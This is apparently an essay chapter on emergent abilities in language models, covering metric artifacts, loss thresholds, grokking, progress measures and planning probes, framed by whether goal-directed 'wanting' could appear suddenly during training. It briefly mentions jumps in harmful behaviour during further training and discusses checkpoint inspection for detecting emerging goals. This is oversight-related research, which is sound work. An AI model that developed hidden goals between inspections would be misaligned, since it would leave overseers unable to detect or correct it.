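Some sudden jumps in measured ability matter even if another metric shows smooth improvement. In a post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a hurdle. He accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under a different metric but denies that all emergent abilities are therefore mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, succeed only if every step is right, and one mistake can throw off all the later steps. All-or-nothing scoring describes such tasks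 accurately.

If an agent must get 50 steps in a row right to fix a program, raising its reliability on each step from 95% to 99% increases its success rate from about 8% to about 61%. The agent may have improved gradually, but a person who relied on it would rightly say that it had gone from nearly useless to fairly useful.

Barak also doubts that the smooth score helps much with prediction. To forecast success on a complex task, researchers have to know the simpler steps that make it up, and they often don't know these until someone has solved the task. They might predict the loss of a much larger model exactly and still be unable to predict which new tasks it would solve. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth measure could exist for tasks such as addition, where the parts are clearly digits, but the parts of a good legal argument are much less obvious.

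Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching might hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought exact matching was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer.

Multiple-choice scoring still has a threshold, though. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.45. Training moves these to 0.34 and 0.41, and further training moves them to 0.38 and 0.37. The model's score on the question stays at zero after the first change and rises to one after the second. If many questions cross over at about the same scale, accuracy jumps. Researchers can look at the probabilities directly to see whether the jumps remain.

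### Does the jump survive a smoother measure?

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found sudden changes that may be new abilities appearing. They trained three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against the models' training loss instead of their size.

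Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on all four.

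To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the right option on the two exams. Like accuracy, it stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. But the Brier score was already improving before that point. Du and colleagues think this improvement didn't show that the models were learning to answer the questions, and a simple calculation supports their view.

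For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's four probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, so if each option is right a quarter of the time, its average is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Neither model's answer depends on the question, so the improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 comes only from removing unjustified confidence.

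Du and colleagues suspect that this is what Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks in question, so the smooth curve ran mostly through scores worse than a uniform guess would get. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their Brier scores. Even if that guess is wrong, a smooth score can rise for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, so replacing a sharp score with a smooth one does not automatically give a more accurate picture.

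Du and colleagues have a good case that on the two exams, something begins at a particular loss. They did not run the same check on the word problems, where a model scores only if its final answer matches exactly, so *p*ᵏ could still explain the flat stretch there. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they warn that losses on different texts are not comparable.

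Exam scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the ability had a definite starting point but did not quite jump. This fits the definition of emergence that Wei and colleagues gave, since the ability is absent on one side of a threshold and present on the other. It fits their comparison with boiling less well, because boiling is a sudden change. If wanting came about in the same way, one could say roughly when it began, even though no copy of the model wanted anything much more than the copy before it.

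The results also suggest that size is a poor variable to plot abilities against. Du and colleagues mention that LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better text. Bigger models have often had abilities that smaller ones lacked because their loss was lower, but there are other ways to lower the loss.

### What "emergence" means elsewhere in science

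Researchers on both sides of this argument took emergence to mean sudden jumps. Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems, argue that scientists in other fields mean something different by it. In their account, a property is emergent only if it allows a new, shorter description of the system that predicts its behavior while leaving out most of the detail. Describing water as a collection of molecules requires the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics describes the same water with a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and makes good predictions without mentioning molecules.

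Krakauer and colleagues add that such a description need not appear abruptly. They list five conditions and say that at least some should hold before anyone speaks of emergence. Only one involves rapid change, and that change must also bring a new organisation that allows a new description. The others concern new organisation that comes with scale, compressed representations inside the system, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on another. On this view, a graph of test scores cannot establish emergence, whatever its shape, because someone would have to find the simpler organisation inside the network that produces the scores.

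This standard is demanding, but it suits the question about wanting better than a search for jumps does. When interpretationists explain behaviour by desires, they use short descriptions of this kind, which predict a great deal without describing the internal mechanism. Desires would then be emergent in roughly the sense that pressure is. Krakauer and colleagues would still require evidence of matching organisation inside the system, whereas an interpretationist such as Dennett would not. Neither view requires desires to appear suddenly.

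The philosopher Vladimír Havlík also thinks the arguments over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he holds that an ability is emergent when it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from what the individual neurons do. His example is a network that recognises cats although no single neuron or layer can. But a network that learned to recognise cats very slowly would also meet this definition, so it doesn't settle whether abilities appear suddenly.

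### The debate in 2026

Few researchers now defend either simple position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have since observed sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations, often by following a single model through training. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

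Much of the early evidence compared networks that had been trained separately, a difficulty that tracking a single model through training avoids. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives a clear example from several Pythia models. Each model was shown a random sequence of tokens twice, and the researchers measured how much better it predicted the sequence the second time. After about a billion tokens of training, the advantage was 0.022, in the units of the loss. At the next checkpoint tested it was 9.7, which is close to perfect copying. The change came very early in a run of 300 billion tokens, and all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it because the measure is continuous. More checkpoints might show values in between, though, and an internal component that copying depends on had already started to form. Grokking is another case in which a single network improves abruptly.

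Chance also matters more than the early papers suggested. Developers usually trained only one large model of each size, so nobody could see what a different random start would have done. Zhao and colleagues' *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that on many tasks, models of the same size either solve the task reliably or fail completely, depending on the random start. Larger models are more likely to succeed. The study followed Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task.

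All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but averaging scores across models can also hide real jumps. Suppose that 1 in 10 models succeeds at one size, 4 in 10 at the next and 8 in 10 at the one after that. The average score rises smoothly from 10% to 40% to 80%, although each model either succeeds or fails. A researcher with only one model of each size might see failure, failure and success, and report a threshold at the third size, when another set of random starts would have put it somewhere else.

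Newer theoretical work builds the choice of measurement into the definitions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the score of a model at scale *s* as the probability that an underlying quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ:

A = P(Z > τ)

A can change sharply with scale even when Z changes smoothly. The work therefore treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the selection of test questions and the wording of the prompt, as well as an examination of the mechanism. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) goes further and defines emergence relative to an observation threshold, so an ability emerges at a given scale only in the sense that it becomes visible there to someone using that threshold.

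### Testing for wanting

A test of wanting could produce a false jump in the same way. Suppose the shortest open route through the maze takes 20 turns, and a single wrong turn leaves the model stuck in a dead end. The table for 20-token answers then applies to turns instead of tokens. As the share of correct turns rose from 80% to 99%, the share of attempts that reach the target could rise from 1% to 82%. An observer who counted only arrivals would think the model had suddenly started pursuing the target, when it had gradually become better at finding its way.

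A more careful test can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher rewords a request in 100 ways and decides that a model wants something only if the model pursues it in at least 95 cases. If each case succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of passing depends on that probability as follows.

| Chance of pursuing the end in each case | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.2% |
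| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 98% | 98% |

The underlying tendency rises by 13 percentage points, while the model's chance of counting as wanting something goes from almost zero to near certainty. The researcher added the cutoff of 95, which isn't part of the concept of wanting, to get a definite answer, and this makes crossing it look like an event in the model's history.

A researcher can test whether a sudden jump depends on the choice of pass mark by moving the mark and seeing whether the date of the jump moves with it. If the tendency rises gradually through training, a pass mark of 60% will put the beginning of wanting much earlier than a pass mark of 95%, and each will make it look fairly abrupt. If the tendency jumps from 10% to 99% between two neighbouring checkpoints, every pass mark from 20% to 90% will give almost the same date. People who chose different marks would then have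 no reason to argue about when the change happened, even if they still disagreed about what to call it.

Reporting the tendency without a pass mark avoids the false jump but raises the question of what a partial score means. In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, says that the task and the metric together implicitly define what people mean by an ability. He points out that a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because nobody concludes from a single slip that the student can't do arithmetic. It is less clear what partial credit for wanting would be. A model that pursues an end in 60 of 100 cases might have a weak desire for it, a strong desire that it often fails to act on, or no desire at all, just a habit that certain phrases trigger.

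The results for each wording might distinguish these possibilities even though the average can't. If the researcher runs each wording many times and finds that the model pursues the end about 60% of the time under every wording, then it has a moderate and fairly general tendency. If it always pursues the end under 60 of the wordings and never under the other 40, then its behaviour depends entirely on the wording. During training, such a model might switch abruptly on one wording at a time while the average rose smoothly.

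## What happens inside a network when an ability appears suddenly?

Researchers have looked inside several small networks whose test scores jumped. Usually the calculation behind the new ability had been developing long before the scores rose, though in a few cases the inside of the network also seems to have changed quickly. The networks were learning arithmetic, simple puzzles or patterns in text, so none of the results directly concerns goals. But researchers could use the same methods to check a claim that a model had suddenly begun to want something.

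### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, which works like arithmetic on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 90 + 10 is 3. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 on this clock. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

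The table for division modulo 97 has 9,312 entries. Researchers trained a network on half of them and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of the training entries right, but on the test entries it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. A researcher who watched only the training accuracy would have seen no reason to continue after the first 1,000 steps.

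Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late the improvement can come. They left out weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In other runs, adding it more than halved the number of examples networks needed. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects, withholding another 1% of the table lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table would take five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. With plenty of data, test accuracy stayed close to training accuracy throughout training.

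The famous jump also took up most of the run, from around step 100,000 to near step 1,000,000. It looks sudden partly because people plot it on a logarithmic axis, where the rise appears late and steep. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch before it would fill only the first tenth of the graph. The long delay after training accuracy peaked is real on either axis.

### How one network learned to add

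In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network of this kind gets its answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and trained for 40,000 steps with weight decay. The network soon got every training pair right, and after about 10,000 steps its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

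The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it does the following:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
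3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower for every other *c*.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn of the clock. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 about 1.4.

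Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. When they deleted everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was only adding noise.

### Tracking the algorithm before it shows

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they could look for it in the network at earlier points in training. They used two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that track how an ability grows before it appears in test scores.

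Both measures start from the scores that the network gives to every possible answer for all 12,769 pairs. A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of waves of different frequencies. To compute the restricted loss, the team kept only the waves that the rotation algorithm uses and measured how good the resulting answers were. A low restricted loss means that the rotation algorithm alone already does the task well.

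The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them. So a low excluded loss means the network still answers the training pairs from memory, and a high one means it has come to depend on the rotations.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
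|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

A circuit is the part of a network's calculation that does a particular job. The rotation circuit formed over about 8,000 steps, while the test loss barely changed. The memorised material was still there, and on unfamiliar pairs its wrong answers outweighed the circuit's right ones. Weight decay favoured the rotation circuit, which does the same work with smaller parameters, and gradually removed the memorised material. Test accuracy jumped during this removal, after the network had learned how to add.

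Some internal quantities changed less smoothly. The sum of the squared parameters fell gently during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. A measure of how far the network had concentrated on a few frequencies also rose sharply during cleanup. Judged by that measure alone, the inside of the network would seem to have changed almost as quickly as the test scores. A smooth progress measure shows that one important part of the change was gradual, but other parts could still have been quick.

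The method also depends on hindsight, because computing the restricted loss at step 5,000 requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come, and that the analysis took a great deal of manual work on one very small network. To use the same approach on wanting, researchers would first have to find the mechanism that makes a finished model pursue a goal, and nobody can do that for a large language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

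### Progress under a flat error curve

Boaz Barak, who compared emergent abilities to clearing a hurdle, had earlier studied a case in which mathematics explains the shape of the curve. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a row of, say, 50 random bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It has to learn which three positions matter from 19,600 possibilities. Knowing only two of them gives no better accuracy than guessing, so the test score doesn't show partial progress.

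In almost every type of network Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Their results suggest that training was not searching at random for the right positions. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs would have succeeded early, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's starting parameters and little on which examples it saw during training.

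They then measured how far the parameters had moved from their starting values and found steady movement during the flat stretch. Training was strengthening the connections to the three relevant positions long before this affected the answers.

For a simplified network, one can calculate the process exactly. The network divides the input into three blocks, each containing one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the three sums. The weight *w* on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two such weights. If all three start equal, this gives

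d*w*/d*t* = *w*²

so that, starting from *w* = 1, *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), and learning is complete at *t* = 1. The weights on the irrelevant bits stay at 1. Suppose that each block has 10,000 irrelevant bits. Their sum is random noise with a typical size of about 100, and a relevant weight has to stand out against it.

| Share of the training time elapsed | Weight on each relevant bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
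| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 97% | 33 | 49% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.7% | 333 | 0.1% |

Barak and colleagues prove that as the number of bits grows, the share of the time that this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100%. The proof assumes smooth training, with no random noise or discrete steps, so a long plateau followed by a rapid drop does not require any discontinuity in the training process.

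The growth of the weights in the table also speeds up. Growing from 1 to 2 takes half the total time, while growing from 100 to 333 takes well under 1% of it. The weights change less abruptly than the error curve suggests, but although they never stop growing, they don't grow at a steady rate.

Some networks learn the puzzle without a plateau. With one kind of unit, in networks of 100 or 1,000 units, the error fell in a roughly straight line from the beginning, so the ability developed smoothly rather than suddenly.

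### Changing the settings removes the delay

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained many networks on small arithmetic tasks, varying the weight decay and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. They sorted the results into four regimes.

| Regime | Over 90% on training examples within 100,000 steps | Over 90% on new examples within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
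|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | |
| Confusion | No | No | |

When Liu and colleagues mapped their results across training settings, grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation. They took this to mean that grokking is a sign of badly chosen settings. They also trained a transformer to add on a 53-hour clock, using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With enough dropout, the network handled new examples within 1,000 steps, without the delay seen in grokking.

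Liu and colleagues chose the sharp cutoffs between their regimes for convenience, so a network with a delay of 999 steps counts as comprehending, while one with a delay of 1,001 counts as grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) instead counts a run as grokking if the network eventually reaches 95% on both training and new examples, but scores below 50% on new ones when it first reaches 95% on the training set. *ExPLAIND* (2025) reports a network adding on a clock with 113 hours that was nearly perfect on its training examples by around step 800, with test accuracy still close to zero, and reached 100% on new examples at step 1,939. This is clearly grokking by the 2026 rule but a close call by the rule of Liu and colleagues, since the delay was about 1,000 steps.

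In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it on arithmetic. So whether an ability appears late and quickly depends on how developers set up the training as well as on the ability. Two teams could train models that pursue the same goal equally well, and only one of them might see a jump during training.

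### Rival explanations of grokking

Circuit efficiency is one explanation for why memorised answers give way to a general rule. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that training produces two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the generalising one is more efficient, meaning that it gives the right answer an equally high score with smaller parameters. Weight decay therefore gradually strengthens the generalising circuit at the memorising one's expense.

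Memorising needs extra parameter strength for every additional example, whereas a general rule covers new examples without any. Below some critical number of training examples, memorising should therefore be more efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict that a network that had learned the general rule would lose it if training continued on too few examples, which nobody had reported before. They trained networks on the full addition table until they were perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was small enough, test accuracy collapsed, an effect they called ungrokking. The collapse happened within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and that range was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted.

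Varma and colleagues also looked for networks in which the two circuits were evenly matched. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least 6 ended with middling test accuracy. One network settled at 83%. Confirmed predictions like these are stronger evidence than a good fit to curves that were already known. But the theory relies on weight decay, and grokking also occurs without it. They accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that training may also favour efficient circuits in some other way.

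In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its parameters increased, which they regard as a counterexample to explanations based on shrinking parameters. In their account, a network can begin by fitting the training data "lazily", making many tiny adjustments that combine its initial internal features but hardly change them. These features are poorly suited to the task, so the solution doesn't work on new examples. Later, in what researchers call the rich regime, the network changes its features and finds a solution that does.

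The number α controls how lazy the network is by multiplying its output. When α is large, tiny parameter updates are enough to fit the training data, so the features barely change. Kumar and colleagues lowered α in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and the delay before it generalized shrank continuously until it vanished. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that grokking marks a fixed boundary in the task.

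The two explanations may be compatible, since Varma and colleagues mainly explain why the network ends up with the general solution and Kumar and colleagues mainly explain why it does so late. Neither explains every case. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no internal features to change. They suggest it could occur in any method that searches for solutions by weighing error against complexity.

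A third proposal is that grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense used in physics. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, a system has two stable states and jumps from one to the other. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise work in which Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived two such states for a two-layer network learning modular addition, one memorising and one generalising. According to their summary, which state is more stable depends on conditions such as the strength of regularisation (the family of techniques that includes weight decay), and the network jumps when the other state becomes more stable. If this is right, grokking is literally a phase transition, at least in this kind of network.

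Recent work has mostly developed the second account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses grokking mathematically as a fast phase that brings the network to the lazy solution, followed by a much slower phase that moves it towards the rich one while the training loss is already close to zero. It notes that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay, so weight decay may speed up the process without causing it. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of a badly initialised network and lists ways to avoid it, such as starting with smaller parameters or scaling up the target values.

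The role of parameter size in grokking remains disputed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that many studies have found a correlation between the two, but that it is still unclear whether one causes the other. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* instead attributes grokking to a mismatch between the parameter settings that work on the training examples and those that work on new ones. On tasks with clocks of 97 to 1,997 hours, a bigger clock also meant more data. As the clock grew, memorisation became rarer and finally disappeared, while immediate comprehension became more common. Grokking appeared mainly in the middle of the range.

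All of these accounts apply best to a network learning one small task. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sharp jump depends on there being no circuits between the memorising and generalising kinds. They expect a network trained on realistic data to have many circuits, which form at different speeds and differ in efficiency. Pursuing a goal in a varied environment probably draws on several skills, such as recognising the target, choosing a route and recovering from errors. If training builds those skills at different speeds, grokking gives little reason to expect goal pursuit to appear all at once.

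### When the inside seems to jump too

The best-known candidate for an abrupt internal change is the induction head. An attention head is a component of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so if a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", the model predicts "Dursley". It relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which records which token came just before each one.

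Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that Olsson and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformers and found an abrupt change in every one with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They measured how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. This gain was below 0.15, in the units of the loss, before the change and about 0.4 afterwards, whatever the size of the model. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability later in the text as it does earlier. The change coincided with the formation of induction heads.

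As in the copying test on the Pythia models, the measure is continuous, so the sudden change is not an effect of the scoring. An identifiable mechanism also formed at the same moment, although its supporting heads had developed first. The last stage may have been fast for the same reason as in the parity network, where each weight grows faster as the others grow. While either head is weak, strengthening the other helps little, so training strengthens both slowly at first and much faster once both are partly in place. If so, the parts of the induction mechanism formed gradually, one after another, and the copying ability that depended on all of them arrived quickly at the end.

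Hong and Hong looked for sudden changes in a much smaller model, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that they trained to predict a collection of Shakespeare's writing one character at a time. During training, they tracked the average length of the words it produced, how many were correct, and how varied the vocabulary was. They also measured how far the word counts departed from a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. They report that these measures shifted together at a distinct point early in training, when the model began producing coherent words instead of fragments. The shift was visible on an ordinary axis but not in the loss curve.

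Several measures shifting at once are more convincing than one, but these measures are not independent, since they all describe the same words. They also measure what the model writes, so they are only indirect evidence about its internals. Some of the shift could come from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a five-letter word as correct only if all five characters are right. The smooth loss curve fits that explanation. Showing whether something inside the model reorganised at the same time would take a study of its internal calculations.

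### Telling a jump from a steep slope

Psychologists studying children faced the same problem. Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages. For example, children come to understand that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change the amount. A quick rise in scores at a certain age could mean that children move to a new stage, or just that they improve quickly. In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed tests drawn from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smoothly changing causes can have abrupt effects. Besides the jump, they looked for scores that fell into two clusters with few in between, and for hysteresis, in which a change happens at a different point in one direction than in the other. Researchers could apply these tests to networks, along with others that are possible only because engineers can save and retrain a network as often as they like.

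The simplest way to test whether a jump is real is to save more checkpoints. If Nanda and colleagues had saved their network only every 5,000 steps, test performance would have seemed to jump between steps 5,000 and 10,000 and again by step 15,000. Saving every 100 steps would give 46 checkpoints in the cleanup phase alone, and performance would appear to rise gradually. If a jump still falls between two neighbouring checkpoints after researchers have repeatedly halved the spacing, it is a better candidate for a real discontinuity. The same test applies to the jumps in harmful behaviour reported during further training.

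A continuous measure removes jumps that come only from the scoring, as it did for some of the emergent abilities in large language models. But one continuous measure is not enough. In the addition experiment, the test loss was continuous and still dropped suddenly, after the restricted loss had been falling for thousands of steps. A measure such as the Brier score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. The most useful measures track the mechanism itself, which is why reverse-engineering a network is worth the effort.

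Researchers can repeat the training from different random starts to see whether a jump happens regularly on that task or happened by chance in one run. They should plot each run separately, because an average can hide the jumps.

Researchers can also look for clusters across many runs. Suppose a team trains the maze model 200 times, stops each run at the same point and counts how often each model reaches its target. If nearly all the models succeed either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, that suggests two distinct states. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, there is no sign of a jump. The 200 networks of Varma and colleagues are a partial example. At least 6 ended with middling accuracy, and many others hovered there for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

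Clusters can still be misleading. Varma and colleagues note that accuracy changes sharply with the ratio between the strengths of the two circuits. Even if that ratio varied evenly across the 200 networks, most would score close to 0% or 100%, so the scoring alone would produce clusters. The evidence is stronger if the clusters also appear in a measure of the circuits themselves.

Hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions, is stronger evidence of a real transition than a steep curve is. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been cooling or warming. If the heating were just a steep function of temperature, the room's past would make no difference. According to Hong and Hong, Rubin and colleagues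 found hysteresis in their model of grokking, as expected of a first-order transition.

A researcher could test whether a real network's final state depends on its training history by varying the number of training examples. One set of networks would train from scratch on datasets of increasing size until they generalised. Another set would train on the full table of examples first, then continue on smaller and smaller parts of it until they stopped generalising, or "ungrokked". If the two changes happened at different dataset sizes, the final state would depend on the network's history.

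The results of Varma and colleagues look a little like hysteresis. A network that has grokked keeps its ability on datasets so small that nobody has seen a new network grok on them. But the time needed to grok rises extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, so the new networks might generalise eventually. Varma and colleagues guess that many of theirs would have. Only longer training can distinguish true hysteresis from slow learning. If the gap between the two thresholds keeps narrowing as training continues, the networks were changing very slowly rather than settling into two stable states.

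### Sudden compared with what?

Training changes a network in small steps, so the network always passes through intermediate states. In the addition experiment, the learning rate and weight decay together shrank each parameter by 0.1% per step. With nothing else acting on it, a parameter would have shrunk to half its size in about 700 steps and to 1% in about 4,600. The cleanup phase, the "sudden" part of grokking, also lasted about 4,600 steps, roughly the time weight decay needed to remove the memorised material.

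Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the timescale. A cleanup of 4,600 steps is slow compared with a single step, fairly quick compared with a run of 40,000, and about half as long as the 9,400 steps before it. The 2.5-billion-token window for the induction heads would be less than 1% of a 300-billion-token Pythia run, but it also doubled the training the models had received up to then.

The best time scale for judging whether a change is sudden depends on why someone is asking. Engineers who inspect a model every 1,000 training steps need to know whether a goal could appear between two inspections, so they should compare the number of steps the change takes with 1,000. Someone asking whether the model passed through borderline cases of wanting needs a much finer scale, since even a 50-step change would produce dozens of intermediate versions of the model.

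## Has the ability to plan appeared suddenly in trained models?

Planning has appeared suddenly by some measures and gradually by others, and its apparent starting point differs between tests of the same models. When planning appears matters more for wanting than when modular addition does, because planning is a goal-directed capacity and Butlin's more demanding form of agency depends on searching ahead.

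Much of the disagreement comes from using three different criteria for planning. Suppose researchers want to know whether the model in the maze plans its route. They could train a probe to read the model's next ten turns from its internal activity before it sets off. If the probe succeeds, the model holds decodable information about what it will do. They could then alter that activity so that the probe reads a different route. If the model then takes that route, it makes causal use of the information. Or they could ignore the model's internals and test for reliable success by checking whether it solves nearly every maze that requires looking ahead.

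A model can meet one criterion for planning without meeting the others. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always produces the same word, or that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although neither task needs a plan. They also found an example in language models, which they asked to continue a story by introducing a new animal. They trained a probe to predict the animal from the model's activity at the end of the request. For Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at almost every layer. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a request that had led to a different animal, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. The models may have stored some of the information at earlier words, which this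 test did not change, but most of the information the probe detected at the end of the request did not affect the story.

A model can also succeed without planning, for instance by memorising the way through each maze.

### One agent learning to push boxes

The fullest record of planning within a single training run comes from the agent that Bush and colleagues studied. It plays Sokoban, a game in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves. Unlike R-Max, it has no table for predicting what its actions will do, so if it plans, it must have learned to. It runs three rounds of calculation before every move, which gives it time to plan.

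Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things about each square of the grid. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both describe the agent's future behaviour, so nobody can know the correct values until the game is over.

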